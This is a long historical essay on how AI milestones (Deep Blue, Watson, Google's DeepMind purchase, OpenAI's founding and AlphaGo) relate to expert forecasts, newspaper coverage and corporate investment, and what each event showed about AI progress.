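| 1989 | Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon | by 1992 |
| 1989 | 43 computer scientists and strong players | mean 2005, median about 2000 |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer | 2010–2020 |

Berliner's forecast comes from a newspaper column, *'Deep Thought' in chess*. The other forecasts come from an online discussion, Phelps and Whitley (1993), *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*. One participant estimated the median from a list of answers in a book, and the mean leaves out people who answered "never".

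Levy's trend line missed by three years, which is very good for an AI forecast made eleven years ahead. Levy himself did not trust it, and chose 2014 when the 43 experts gave their dates in 1989. Hyatt had said 2000 in that survey but moved his date later after years of trouble with one problem, the isolated passed pawn. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and his program could not search deeply enough to tell which. He knew more than almost anyone about what programs did badly, and this made his forecast worse. The trend line reflected only that programmers had kept overcoming difficulties of that kind.

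People who followed the ratings therefore had reason to expect a computer champion in the 1990s, but few experts expected one that May. Most predicted that Kasparov would score at least four points out of six, because he had dominated the end of the 1996 match and had just won game after game against the world's best players. Schaeffer and Plaat write that most of the computer chess community did not yet expect the victory. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who provided commentary for the audience, had thought Kasparov would win easily. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), Drew McDermott, who had warned of an "AI winter" in 1984, admitted that he had told his students a year earlier that computers were many years from challenging the best players. *ComputerChess History*, written before the match, called Kasparov's defeat inevitable but said it might take a few more years. That prediction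 was wrong only about the timing, whereas a member of the public who thought that chess required a human mind had to revise a more basic belief.

The match did not settle who was stronger, because a Kasparov win in the last game would have reversed the score. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. Levy (1997) placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Ratings compiled from thousands of games between programs show that the defeat, which looked sudden to the public, came during a long period of regular progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years, and new hardware explains part of it. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the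 human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program's rating passes the best human's only in 2006, nine years after the match.

### What IBM gained

IBM put up $1.1 million in prize money and kept the winner's share of $700,000. It estimated that the match generated $500 million of free publicity, twice its estimate for 1996. The press room had space for 90 people, but IBM eventually accredited more than 300. Newsweek's cover story called the match "The Brain's Last Stand". According to Quill & Quire (1997), editorial writers asked in the following weeks whether machines could think and whether people were obsolete.

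IBM's shares rose by more than $4 after the second game and by more than $10 in total, to a record high. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* credits favorable publicity with adding billions to IBM's value and mentions a boom in supercomputer sales. As with the story about Arthur Samuel's checkers program, nobody has subtracted the movement of the wider market from these gains. The publicity estimate is also IBM's own and measures what the coverage would have cost as advertising, not what the company earned from it.

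IBM did not advertise Deep Blue's win as a breakthrough in AI. Simon and Munakata noticed that the company avoided the term "AI" and talked almost entirely about its parallel computer, a model that businesses could buy. Journalists and commentators made most of the wider claims about the future of the mind.

### Does success at a game predict wider ability?

A person's skill at chess suggests an ability to plan and concentrate that is useful elsewhere. Whether a machine's skill suggests the same depends on how it came to play well. McDermott pointed out that Deep Blue could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or hold a conversation about the game. But he rejected the popular argument that it could not be intelligent because it only searched "blindly". He argued that any explanation of intelligence, including that of a brain made of neurons, must eventually break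 it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. He considered the program a little bit intelligent about one extremely narrow subject.

John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, had a more technical complaint. He argued in *AI as Sport* (1997) that chess programmers had won by abandoning the methods that harder problems require. Early programs, like human players, looked only at the more promising moves. Around 1969 programmers found that examining every move worked better, because the early programs sometimes discarded good ones. This was practical with about 40 moves to consider, but Go has up to 361. People also divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and study each part before asking how they interact, while chess programs always treated the board as a whole. McCarthy imagined a board 32 squares wide instead of eight, on which people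 would play almost as well as before but a program like Deep Blue could no longer search deeply. He compared computer chess to what genetics would be if geneticists had spent their careers breeding fruit flies for racing.

McCarthy's objection was older than the match. At *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a discussion at a leading AI conference, David Wilkins argued that chess had serious limitations as a test and that Go was a better one. This weakens the suspicion that McCarthy was moving the goalposts when he explained, after the match, why a famous goal mattered less than people had thought.

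Simon and Munakata were more hopeful. They saw the match as proof that speed has to be combined with knowledge, and listed fields where the combination might help, including weather forecasting, medical diagnosis and financial analysis. They also recommended that programs learn patterns, because human programmers could not keep supplying them. Their advice about learning has held up better than their list of fields. In IoT World Today's *25 Years Ago Today* (2022), Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, attributed the huge growth in AI's abilities since 1997 mostly to machine learning, which was not the main source of Deep Blue's strength.

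The roboticist Hans Moravec took Deep Blue's match against Kasparov as support for his method of forecasting AI from computing power. He calculated that Deep Blue had about 3 percent of the processing power of a human brain, and in Moravec (1998), *ROBOT*, he called it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 3 percent. The support is weak, because an efficiency of 1 or 10 percent would have sounded about as plausible, so the same reasoning could have fit a Deep Blue win several years earlier or later.

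Kasparov had trouble judging the machine from its moves. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and made a quiet bishop move that he thought only the world's top players could find. He suggested that a person had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the program spent about 15 minutes on the move, five times its usual allowance, and found that its first choice would give Kasparov too much in return. According to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, Campbell revealed long afterwards that another move that unsettled Kasparov, an apparently illogical sacrifice, was a glitch. If a world champion could mistake a long calculation and a software fault for human-like insight, newspaper readers could hardly tell from the games what else the machine could do.

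Years later Kasparov was more optimistic about AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. He suggested in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* that people might copy its approach in any field where a machine can generate its own knowledge. Researchers can test this claim by trying the method on other problems. The claim also resembles Yudkowsky's argument about the Riemann proof. There was little evidence, even in 1997, that Deep Blue's techniques would carry over.

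### Three decades of The New York Times

Researchers can use newspaper archives to check whether the match changed how much attention AI received. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) collected every article The New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million. They kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

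Three paid online workers read each paragraph. On five-point scales, they rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They then ticked, on a fixed list, any hopes and concerns it expressed. The hopes included better health care, education and transport. The concerns included job losses, military uses, machines without ethics, slow progress and loss of human control. The researchers averaged the ratings, discarded paragraphs that were not about AI and grouped the rest by article. They then divided the number of AI articles in each year by the total number of articles the newspaper printed that year.

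AI's share of the paper fell with the downturn that began in 1987 and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose sharply only from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The particular hopes and fears changed more than the general tone:

- Fear of losing control of AI more than tripled as a share of AI articles between the 1980s and the last years of the study.
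- Worry about ethics and jobs grew, while the hope that AI would make work easier became less common.
- Hopes for health care and education rose.
- Complaints about slow progress peaked in 1988 and then declined. Many of the later articles with this label were looking back at earlier disappointments.

The tone ratings are less reliable than the article counts. Workers agreed 97 percent of the time on whether a paragraph related to AI, but only 70 percent on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as expressing a hope or concern if at least one of its three readers marked it that way. When they checked this rule on military uses, they found that about one in five of the counted paragraphs did not express the concern. Requiring two votes removed these errors but lost 41 percent of the genuine cases. The fear of losing control appears only 231 times in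 thirty years, fewer than eight times a year on average, so its frequency in any one year is uncertain, though the upward trend is clear.

### What the archive shows about Deep Blue

Fast and Horvitz measured how strongly the newspaper's own index terms were associated with AI articles in each period. Space weapons stood out in the late 1980s and driverless vehicles after 2010. Chess was among the leading terms for 1995 to 1999, along with Mars and the Hubble telescope. Deep Blue thus changed what journalists talked about when they mentioned AI, but it did not lead to a lasting increase in how often they mentioned it, since the big rise began twelve years later.

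That rules out the strongest claim, that the match permanently raised public attention to AI. A shorter effect remains possible, because the match lasted nine days and a burst of articles in May 1997 would barely show in a yearly total. The search may also have missed some coverage, since a paragraph about "the computer" or "the machine" counted only if it also used one of the three search terms, and IBM was avoiding the most important one. Weekly counts of articles about Deep Blue, whatever words they used, would be a better test.

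No obvious demonstration explains the rise in 2009 either. Fast and Horvitz say its cause is unclear, but note that it followed the return of neural networks in speech and image recognition and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists had discussed the long-term risks of AI. Horvitz had helped to lead that project, so he was well placed to know about it but was not a neutral judge of its importance. If the meeting did matter, experts discussing the future attracted more lasting coverage than a machine beating a champion.

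All of this evidence comes from one newspaper with a national, educated readership. Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, added The Washington Post and extended the period to 2020. They sorted 10,089 articles by topic and read about a tenth of them closely. They too judged the coverage more optimistic than pessimistic, although two of the three most common ways of presenting AI and automation were negative. One stressed the technology's faults and the other the conflicts it causes. They called another way of presenting it the "Kasparov syndrome", the fear that machines will outclass people and take away some of their autonomy. Journalists mostly expressed this fear about work. Sport, the topic that included chess matches against computers, was the least common of the ten.

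News coverage may not match what the public believes, so Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and ran it on comments about AI that Reddit users posted from 2010 to 2015. The fear of losing control grew there too. This makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newsroom, but Reddit users are not typical of the public, and the check covered one concern over five years. Later studies differ on the tone of coverage. Most of the 30 studies in a review cited by the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* found largely positive coverage, while *Disappointment or hype?* found a cautious tone in three American dailies.

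### Watson's move from quiz show to hospital

IBM's next famous contest came in February 2011, when its Watson system won the American quiz show Jeopardy! against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful players. The clues involve puns and indirect hints, so the task looked much closer to ordinary language than chess did. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored the evidence for each, and pressed the buzzer only when the best answer scored high enough. Newspaper coverage had begun to rise more than a year before the win, so the win cannot have started the rise.

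This time IBM did promise that the skill would carry over to other fields. It presented medicine as a natural next step because doctors also have to weigh evidence from more text than anyone can read. By 2013 The New York Times was reporting that Watson's technology was helping doctors make diagnoses in a research project at the Cleveland Clinic. Fast and Horvitz quote this passage as an example of the growing hope for AI in health care. IBM also worked with two leading cancer centres, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and MD Anderson in Houston, on systems to recommend treatments.

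Journalists had long been receptive to such promises. *The AI doctor will see you now* (Bunz and Braghieri, 2022) examined 365 articles on AI and medicine from The Wall Street Journal, The Daily Telegraph and The Guardian between 1980 and 2019, and found that they tended to present the machines as better than doctors. One headline from the 1990s said that a computer "brain" had outperformed doctors at diagnosing heart attacks. The experiment behind it covered 331 patients at one San Diego hospital, and its author had concluded only that the program might be a valuable aid.

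Watson's results in hospitals were disappointing. MD Anderson stopped its project after spending more than $62 million. University of Texas auditors found that the system was not in clinical use and did not work with the hospital's new patient records. They examined spending and contracts, and gave no opinion on the quality of the system's advice. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal documents in which IBM's own specialists described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations by its cancer system. Doctors had trained that system largely on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records.

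Results were better in Bangalore, where doctors at the Manipal hospital compared Watson's advice with their own cancer board's decisions on 638 breast cancer cases and found 93 percent agreement. They counted a case as agreement if Watson listed the board's choice as either recommended or merely worth considering. Such agreement can show that a system's advice is roughly in line with specialists' decisions, but it can't show that using the system helps patients. A hospital also gains little from a machine that repeats what its doctors have already decided.

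Watson's Jeopardy! win was good evidence that a computer could find facts in a large body of text, but it wasn't much evidence that one could choose a cancer treatment. A quiz clue has one correct answer that the producers already know, and Watson's engineers could practise on thousands of old clues. In cancer care, a patient's record is incomplete, specialists may disagree about the best treatment, and the result may take years to appear.

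In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The companies did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at around $1 billion. IBM had paid $2.6 billion in 2016 for Truven Health Analytics, one of the firms it bought to build the division. The sale consisted mainly of health databases and imaging software, so the loss reflects IBM's overall investment in medical data and not only the performance of the system that won Jeopardy!.

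## Google's purchase of DeepMind and what it was taken to show

IBM bought medical-data firms to turn a famous demonstration into a business. In 2013, Google and its competitors also began paying large sums for small groups of AI researchers who had nothing to sell yet. The most prominent of these deals was Google's January 2014 purchase of DeepMind, a London laboratory with about 50 staff.

### The ImageNet result and an auction by email

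ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2010 its organisers started an annual contest for programs that recognise what a photograph shows. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Each program then made five guesses for each of about 150,000 test pictures, and the organisers counted an error if none was correct.

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3 percent (ImageNet 2012). The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 percent, and the next three teams had between 27.0 and 29.6 percent. The Toronto team used extra training pictures for its best entry, but its error rate without them was still only 16.4 percent.

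Most of the other teams measured features that researchers had designed, such as patterns of edges and color, and trained only the final step of sorting those measurements into categories. The Toronto team trained a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers directly on the pixels. Training took about a week on two graphics processors. The result was much better evidence than the Georgetown translations of 1954, because the organisers chose the test pictures and kept the answers hidden. A lead of ten points would have been very unlikely unless the network was better at recognising photographs. It was still unclear whether such networks would do as well at tasks other than perception.

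The Chinese company Baidu soon offered Hinton $12 million for his work. According to *Genius Makers*, a later book by the journalist Cade Metz based on interviews, Hinton instead followed a Toronto lawyer's advice and founded a company called DNNresearch with his two students, then auctioned it from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and the young DeepMind sent in bids by email. Google won and paid $44 million, a price that The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) also gives.

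A benchmark result led directly to this purchase, since the company had no product and almost no history. But the price more than tripled between Baidu's offer and the end of the auction, although the result and the three people were the same. Baidu may have started low, but the $44 million still reflected competition for the research as well as its quality.

### What Google bought, and for how much

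DeepMind specialised in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from occasional rewards instead of labelled examples. Yoshua Bengio, a neural network researcher in Montreal, compared this to learning only your grade on a test and not which answers were wrong. In December 2013 DeepMind published a paper about a program that had learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It played Breakout, Enduro and Pong better than an expert human, but did less well at Q*bert and Space Invaders, where the best strategy is less obvious, according to MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014).

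Google confirmed the purchase on January 26, 2014, but would not disclose the price. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quoted the technology site Re/code's figure of $400 million, while *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported more than $500 million. British newspaper reports differed over whether the figure of 400 million was in dollars or pounds. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up UK artificial intelligence company DeepMind for $400m* converted the price to £242 million, but its *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* put it at £400 million. The Independent switched from the lower figure to the higher within about three hours, and its revised article, *Google buys UK artificial intelligence start-up DeepMind for £400m*, equated £400 million with $650 million. The highest of these estimates is more than 60 percent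 above the lowest.

Accounts of Facebook's part differ too. TheDomains' *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm Deep Mind* (2014) includes a passage from Efrati's article that mentions serious talks between Facebook and DeepMind in late 2013, which had ended for unclear reasons. Analysts told the Financial Times that Google had offered better terms, according to USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014). Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, published twelve years later, differs. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of the biography, Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down because Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The two versions are compatible if "better terms" meant something other than money. But the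 later one flatters Hassabis, and hindsight may have influenced it.

Efrati also reported that, as the most unusual condition of the sale, Google would set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. His sources were two people familiar with the deal.

### What people concluded at the time

DeepMind's website was a single page, so journalists interpreted the purchase based on what else they knew about Google. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* counted it as Google's ninth robotics-oriented purchase in little more than a year. Soon afterwards, Gizmodo's *Google's AI Dreams Are For Search, Not Robotics* repeated a report that the team would answer to Jeff Dean, a senior engineer on Google's search systems. Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, thought that Google wanted to predict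 what users would search for. The Conversation's *What does Google want with DeepMind?* gave the boldest interpretation, taking the price and Facebook's interest as signs that the firm was worth backing and announcing a "golden age of AI".

Machine-learning researchers were more impressed by DeepMind's staff than by its technology. Mikio Braun (2014), in *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?*, called the Atari program technically impressive but close to the published state of the art. He doubted that DeepMind was any nearer to "solving AI" than other researchers. Bengio told MIT Technology Review that industry's efforts were on the way towards AI "but still far from it". Another researcher, speaking anonymously to Re/code, dismissed the ethics board as self-aggrandizement.

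People who already worried about AI paid the most attention to the ethics board. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of an institute that studied the dangers of advanced AI, called the purchase the big AI news of the month and pointed out that Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, took those dangers seriously. The ethicists Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what had worried DeepMind enough to insist on one. A Harvard blog post, *Google, DeepMind, society too must ask more ethical questions* (2014), urged society to treat the board as a sign that it should do more legal and ethical thinking of its own.

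In *Google may be trying to take over the world*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, one participant asked whether anyone had warned Google against killing all humans by accident. Another thought the purchase might even delay dangerous AI if Google put DeepMind's programmers to work on smart cars.

Some commentators took the ethics board as evidence of how soon advanced AI would arrive. Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* quoted a profile of Hassabis that treated the board as a strong indication that he expected rapid progress. He may well have expected that, but the board was weak evidence of it. Legg had already called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview, and founders with such views would probably have wanted a board regardless of their latest results.

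These reactions show attention and some worry, but no survey seems to have measured whether the purchase changed anyone's timeline.

### What a purchase can reveal

A buyer can ask to see unpublished work, and it loses money if it misjudges what it sees. When a company pays more than the public record justifies, it may have seen something better than what was published, so outsiders should raise their estimate of progress a little. The price Google paid for DeepMind hardly required a secret result to explain it. Braun was shocked by the figure at first, but came to think the staff alone probably justified it.

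The risk was also small for a company of Google's size. The Christian Science Monitor put Google's available money at $56.5 billion, and even $650 million was little more than 1 percent of that. To take an invented figure, if owning the first general-purpose AI would have been worth $100 billion to Google, a $500 million purchase would have broken even by raising Google's chance of owning it by half a percentage point. Google could have made this bet while believing it would almost certainly fail, so the size of a payment is weak evidence of how likely the buyer thinks success is.

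Most people who knew the field thought Google was mainly buying staff. Bengio estimated that there were only about 50 experts in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) in the world, many of them still students, and that DeepMind had about a dozen. Braun put the number of people who had mastered the technology in the low hundreds.

The prices fit this explanation fairly well. Google paid nearly $15 million per person for DNNresearch. The reported prices for DeepMind come to between $8 million and $13 million for each of its 50 employees, or between $33 million and $54 million each if only its dozen experts are counted. Outsiders should infer from a high price per person that companies expect a method to be profitable and that few people know how to use it. The price would fall if universities trained more people to use the method, even if AI kept improving at the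 same rate.

If Google wanted a better search engine, outsiders should infer even less from the purchase. Google has so many users that it can recover a large sum from a slight improvement, so the purchase would show that a narrow technique was close to being useful, but would be little evidence about when machines will match people at everything. The profile of Hassabis mentioned that he was reluctant to discuss applications, which suggests that a particular product was not the main attraction, at least for him.

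Google might also have wanted to keep DeepMind away from Facebook. When two companies want to buy a laboratory, one may be interested mainly because the other is, so their interest does not necessarily reflect two independent judgements of its value. A reader of Braun's article predicted at the time that other companies would be afraid of missing out. A bidding contest is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of a laboratory's value than one company's interest, but weaker evidence than an independent judgement from each bidder.

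Finally, buyers sometimes overpay. When several companies bid for something of uncertain value, the one that most overestimates it tends to win, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Braun recalled two earlier companies, WhizBang! Labs and BIOwulf, that had hired many bright researchers to work on whatever interested them. Such companies often closed after a few years because their staff pursued their own interests and neglected the business. If a buyer has overpaid, outsiders can learn nothing about AI's progress from the purchase.

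Google's acquisitions in those months had mixed results. Boston Dynamics, the most famous of the robotics companies it had bought, was for sale again within a few years, and the Japanese firm SoftBank agreed to buy it in 2017. DeepMind now looks like a far-sighted purchase partly because people remember it better than the others. To find out whether such purchases predict progress, a researcher would have to list them all as they happen and check each one later.

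Google's spending on DeepMind after the purchase is better evidence of what it believed. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million before tax, or about $660 million, according to a Wall Street Journal article that ArnoldIT's *Google DeepMind* (2021) quotes. That one-year loss was at least as large as any reported purchase price. By then Google had been able to inspect DeepMind's work from the inside for five years, and it was still paying for about 1,000 staff.

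### Laboratories, salaries and students

The rush to hire AI researchers had begun before the DeepMind deal, though the deal made it far more visible. Facebook set up a deep-learning group in September 2013 and recruited Yann LeCun of New York University to run it that December. Braun also mentions a new Amazon laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. A month before the purchase, Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, estimated that his company employed more than 5 percent but less than half of the world's leading machine-learning experts.

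Deep-learning experts could already command seven-figure salaries, according to the head of Microsoft Research, who compared their pay to that of some first-year NFL quarterbacks. Companies also offered researchers more computing power than universities could. Norvig recalled asking Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. Bengio stayed at his university, saying that ten times the pay would not make him happier. But companies had begun to send him grants because they realised they would soon run out of recruits, and he planned to increase his number of graduate students from four to 15. Companies were hiring senior researchers away from universities while paying to train their successors.

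Technology companies spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010, according to data in The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016). Because that comparison starts two years before the ImageNet result, it can't separate the effect of the DeepMind purchase from the effect of general enthusiasm for AI.

### OpenAI as a reaction to Google

The founding of OpenAI is the best-documented consequence of the purchase, because a lawsuit made its founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects the released messages. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the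 world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation, and OpenAI was publicly announced that December.

Musk gave a more personal explanation in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes his testimony: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Page, a co-founder of Google, had reportedly used the word for someone who prefers humans to digital forms of life. Musk also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Michigan Public (2026), his conversations with Page persuaded him that a nonprofit was necessary.

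The quarrel is hard to accept as the whole reason because of the dates. Musk placed it in 2015, and Big Think puts it in the summer, a few weeks before the dinner where the founders conceived OpenAI. But Altman had already proposed the idea in May. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, before Google bought DeepMind. Musk was also seeking more than $150 billion in damages for what he called a betrayal of the founding mission, so he had a strong interest in how the jury understood that mission. Altman's email is more reliable on this point because he wrote it before there was anything to dispute.

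Altman wrote about Google and did not mention DeepMind, so his email does not show that the purchase itself was decisive. Google already had Hinton and many other leading researchers. DeepMind clearly mattered a great deal to Musk, who had invested in it and, according to the LessWrong review, had tried to buy it himself. In a February 2016 email quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

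OpenAI also had to compete with DeepMind for staff. It planned to pay its founding members a base salary of $175,000, according to Business Insider. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Altman then heard DeepMind was about to make them all "massive counteroffers". Sutskever, who had joined Google through the 2012 auction, left to help found OpenAI.

Galanos argues that since about 2010, influential people with no technical expertise in AI have shaped public expectations more than specialists have. Musk and Altman fit this description, but they were partly repeating what specialists such as Legg had been saying for years. Their fear of Google led them to start a laboratory, but they could not have made it work without Sutskever and other researchers who shared their ambitions.

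### Did the purchase report progress or cause it?

In January 2014 DeepMind had a strong team and a good paper about Atari games. The achievements that later made the purchase look shrewd, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo, came after Google had started paying for DeepMind's computers and staff, so they reflect Google's funding as well as its foresight. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby's biography presents a parent company with plenty of cash as the great advantage Hassabis gained from the sale.

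How much Google's money added is harder to judge, because nobody knows what the researchers would have done without it. Facebook or Musk might have bought the laboratory, or its staff might have left for other companies and had similar ideas there. DeepMind had already raised about $50 million from investors, but that would have covered less than a month and a half of losses at the 2019 rate. Google's money probably brought forward the projects that needed the most computing power and made less difference to ideas that a small team could test cheaply.

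The purchase also affected progress by worrying other people. When a company buys a laboratory to get ahead, its rivals may found or fund another, and the extra competition can speed up the whole field. The emails show that Altman and Musk reasoned roughly this way about Google. They founded OpenAI because they wanted a safer alternative to a single dominant company, and it became Google's strongest competitor.

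## AlphaGo, how far it surprised experts and how governments reacted

DeepMind's first famous result under Google's ownership was in Go, which critics of computer chess had recommended as a harder test. Its program AlphaGo beat a professional player in October 2015 and one of the world's best players in March 2016. DeepMind said that experts had thought this was at least a decade away. Two days after the second match, South Korea's president announced a large AI fund, and commentators later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". Forecasts and government plans from before the matches show how much AlphaGo actually surprised experts and changed government policy.

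### Why the methods used for chess failed

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture the opponent's stones. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, lists about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game for Go, compared with about 35 moves and 80 turns for chess. These figures imply roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go, more than 10^200 times as many as in chess.

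Go was hard for computers partly because of its size and partly because its positions are hard to score. Chess programs like Deep Blue score positions largely by adding up the value of the pieces. Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on which groups will survive to the end of a long game. From about 2005, programmers avoided this difficulty with *Monte Carlo tree search* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014, *Go-bot, go*). The program finishes the game with random moves for both sides, many thousands of times, and counts the wins. If 73 percent of the random games that begin with one move end in a win, and only 54 percent of those that begin with another, the first move is probably better. The program then uses more of its simulations on the moves that look promising.

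The method worked surprisingly well. In 2009 a program called Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, on a small 9-by-9 board. Another program, Crazy Stone, beat a top professional on the full board, but only with a four-stone head start. In July 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that progress had slowed over the previous few years. They expected programs to match the human masters "eventually" but gave no date.

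### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks like those that had won the ImageNet contest. These networks treated the board as a small picture. DeepMind first trained a *policy network*, which gives every legal move a probability, to imitate strong human players. It learned from about 30 million positions in games played on KGS, an online Go server, until it could predict the human's move 57 percent of the time, compared with the previous record of 44 percent.

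A copy of this network then played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the network's moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. After one day of this training, the network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead. Earlier networks that only imitated people had won 11 percent of theirs.

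The third stage produced the scoring method that Go programs had lacked, a *value network* that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised their outcomes and evaluated new positions badly. The team therefore generated 30 million new games with the self-play network and took only one position from each.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with search. In each simulation it followed the move with the highest value of

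**Q + u, where u is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)**

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, *P* is the probability the imitation network gives the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. At first the search mostly followed moves that people would play. As *N* grew, the bonus *u* shrank (nine visits cut it to a tenth), so simulation results came to count for more than the imitation network's probabilities. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end. After the search, it played the move it had tried most often.

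AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, but hardly any of its parts were new. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, notes that most of them are familiar to students in her reinforcement learning class at Cornell University, and agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "a very, very simple program". DeepMind combined these parts and added a great deal of computing power and careful engineering.

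### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Fan Hui, the European champion, played AlphaGo behind closed doors in London from October 5 to 9, 2015. AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of five informal games played with less thinking time. Press reports often left out Fan Hui's two informal wins. DeepMind announced the result on January 27, 2016.

Lee Sedol of South Korea was a far stronger opponent than Fan Hui and one of the best players of the previous decade. AlphaGo beat him four games to one in Seoul between March 9 and 15, 2016. Lee won the fourth game, and *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that every game ended in a resignation. He faced a later version of the program than Fan Hui had. DeepMind's *AlphaGo tutorial slides* label the October program version 13 and the Seoul program version 18.

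In the second game AlphaGo played Move 37, which nearly all commentators said no human would have chosen. The imitation network gave a strong human a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it, so the move started with almost no bonus and the search had to find its merits from simulated results. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities until he saw this move, and that AlphaGo was surely creative.

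In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore dates superhuman play to 2017, more than 30 years after programs passed human beginners.

### Where the "decade" came from

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had previously believed a win over a professional to be "at least a decade away", and cited three works. Two date from 2000 and 2002, more than a decade before AlphaGo's win. The third was an article by Alan Levinovitz that Wired published on May 12, 2014, according to American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014). In it, Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone and helped invent Monte Carlo tree search, guessed that a win was about ten years away. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 17 months after the article appeared.

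The claim about experts' predictions became stronger as people repeated it. On the day of the announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo*, a post for a general audience, that "experts" had predicted it would take at least ten more years for a computer to beat one of the world's elite professionals. Beating an elite professional is harder than beating Fan Hui, whose professional rank was the second lowest of nine. In the last retelling, Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo*, AI experts had said that "even 2030 would be a stretch".

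Miles Brundage, who studied AI forecasting, objected to the claim before Lee Sedol had played AlphaGo. He wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that he knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts expected of computer Go, and that the pessimism was far from unanimous. He and others had said publicly, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. At a 2015 conference, he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, and Bowling said superhuman Go was at most five years away. Experts at a gathering on game AI had also generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

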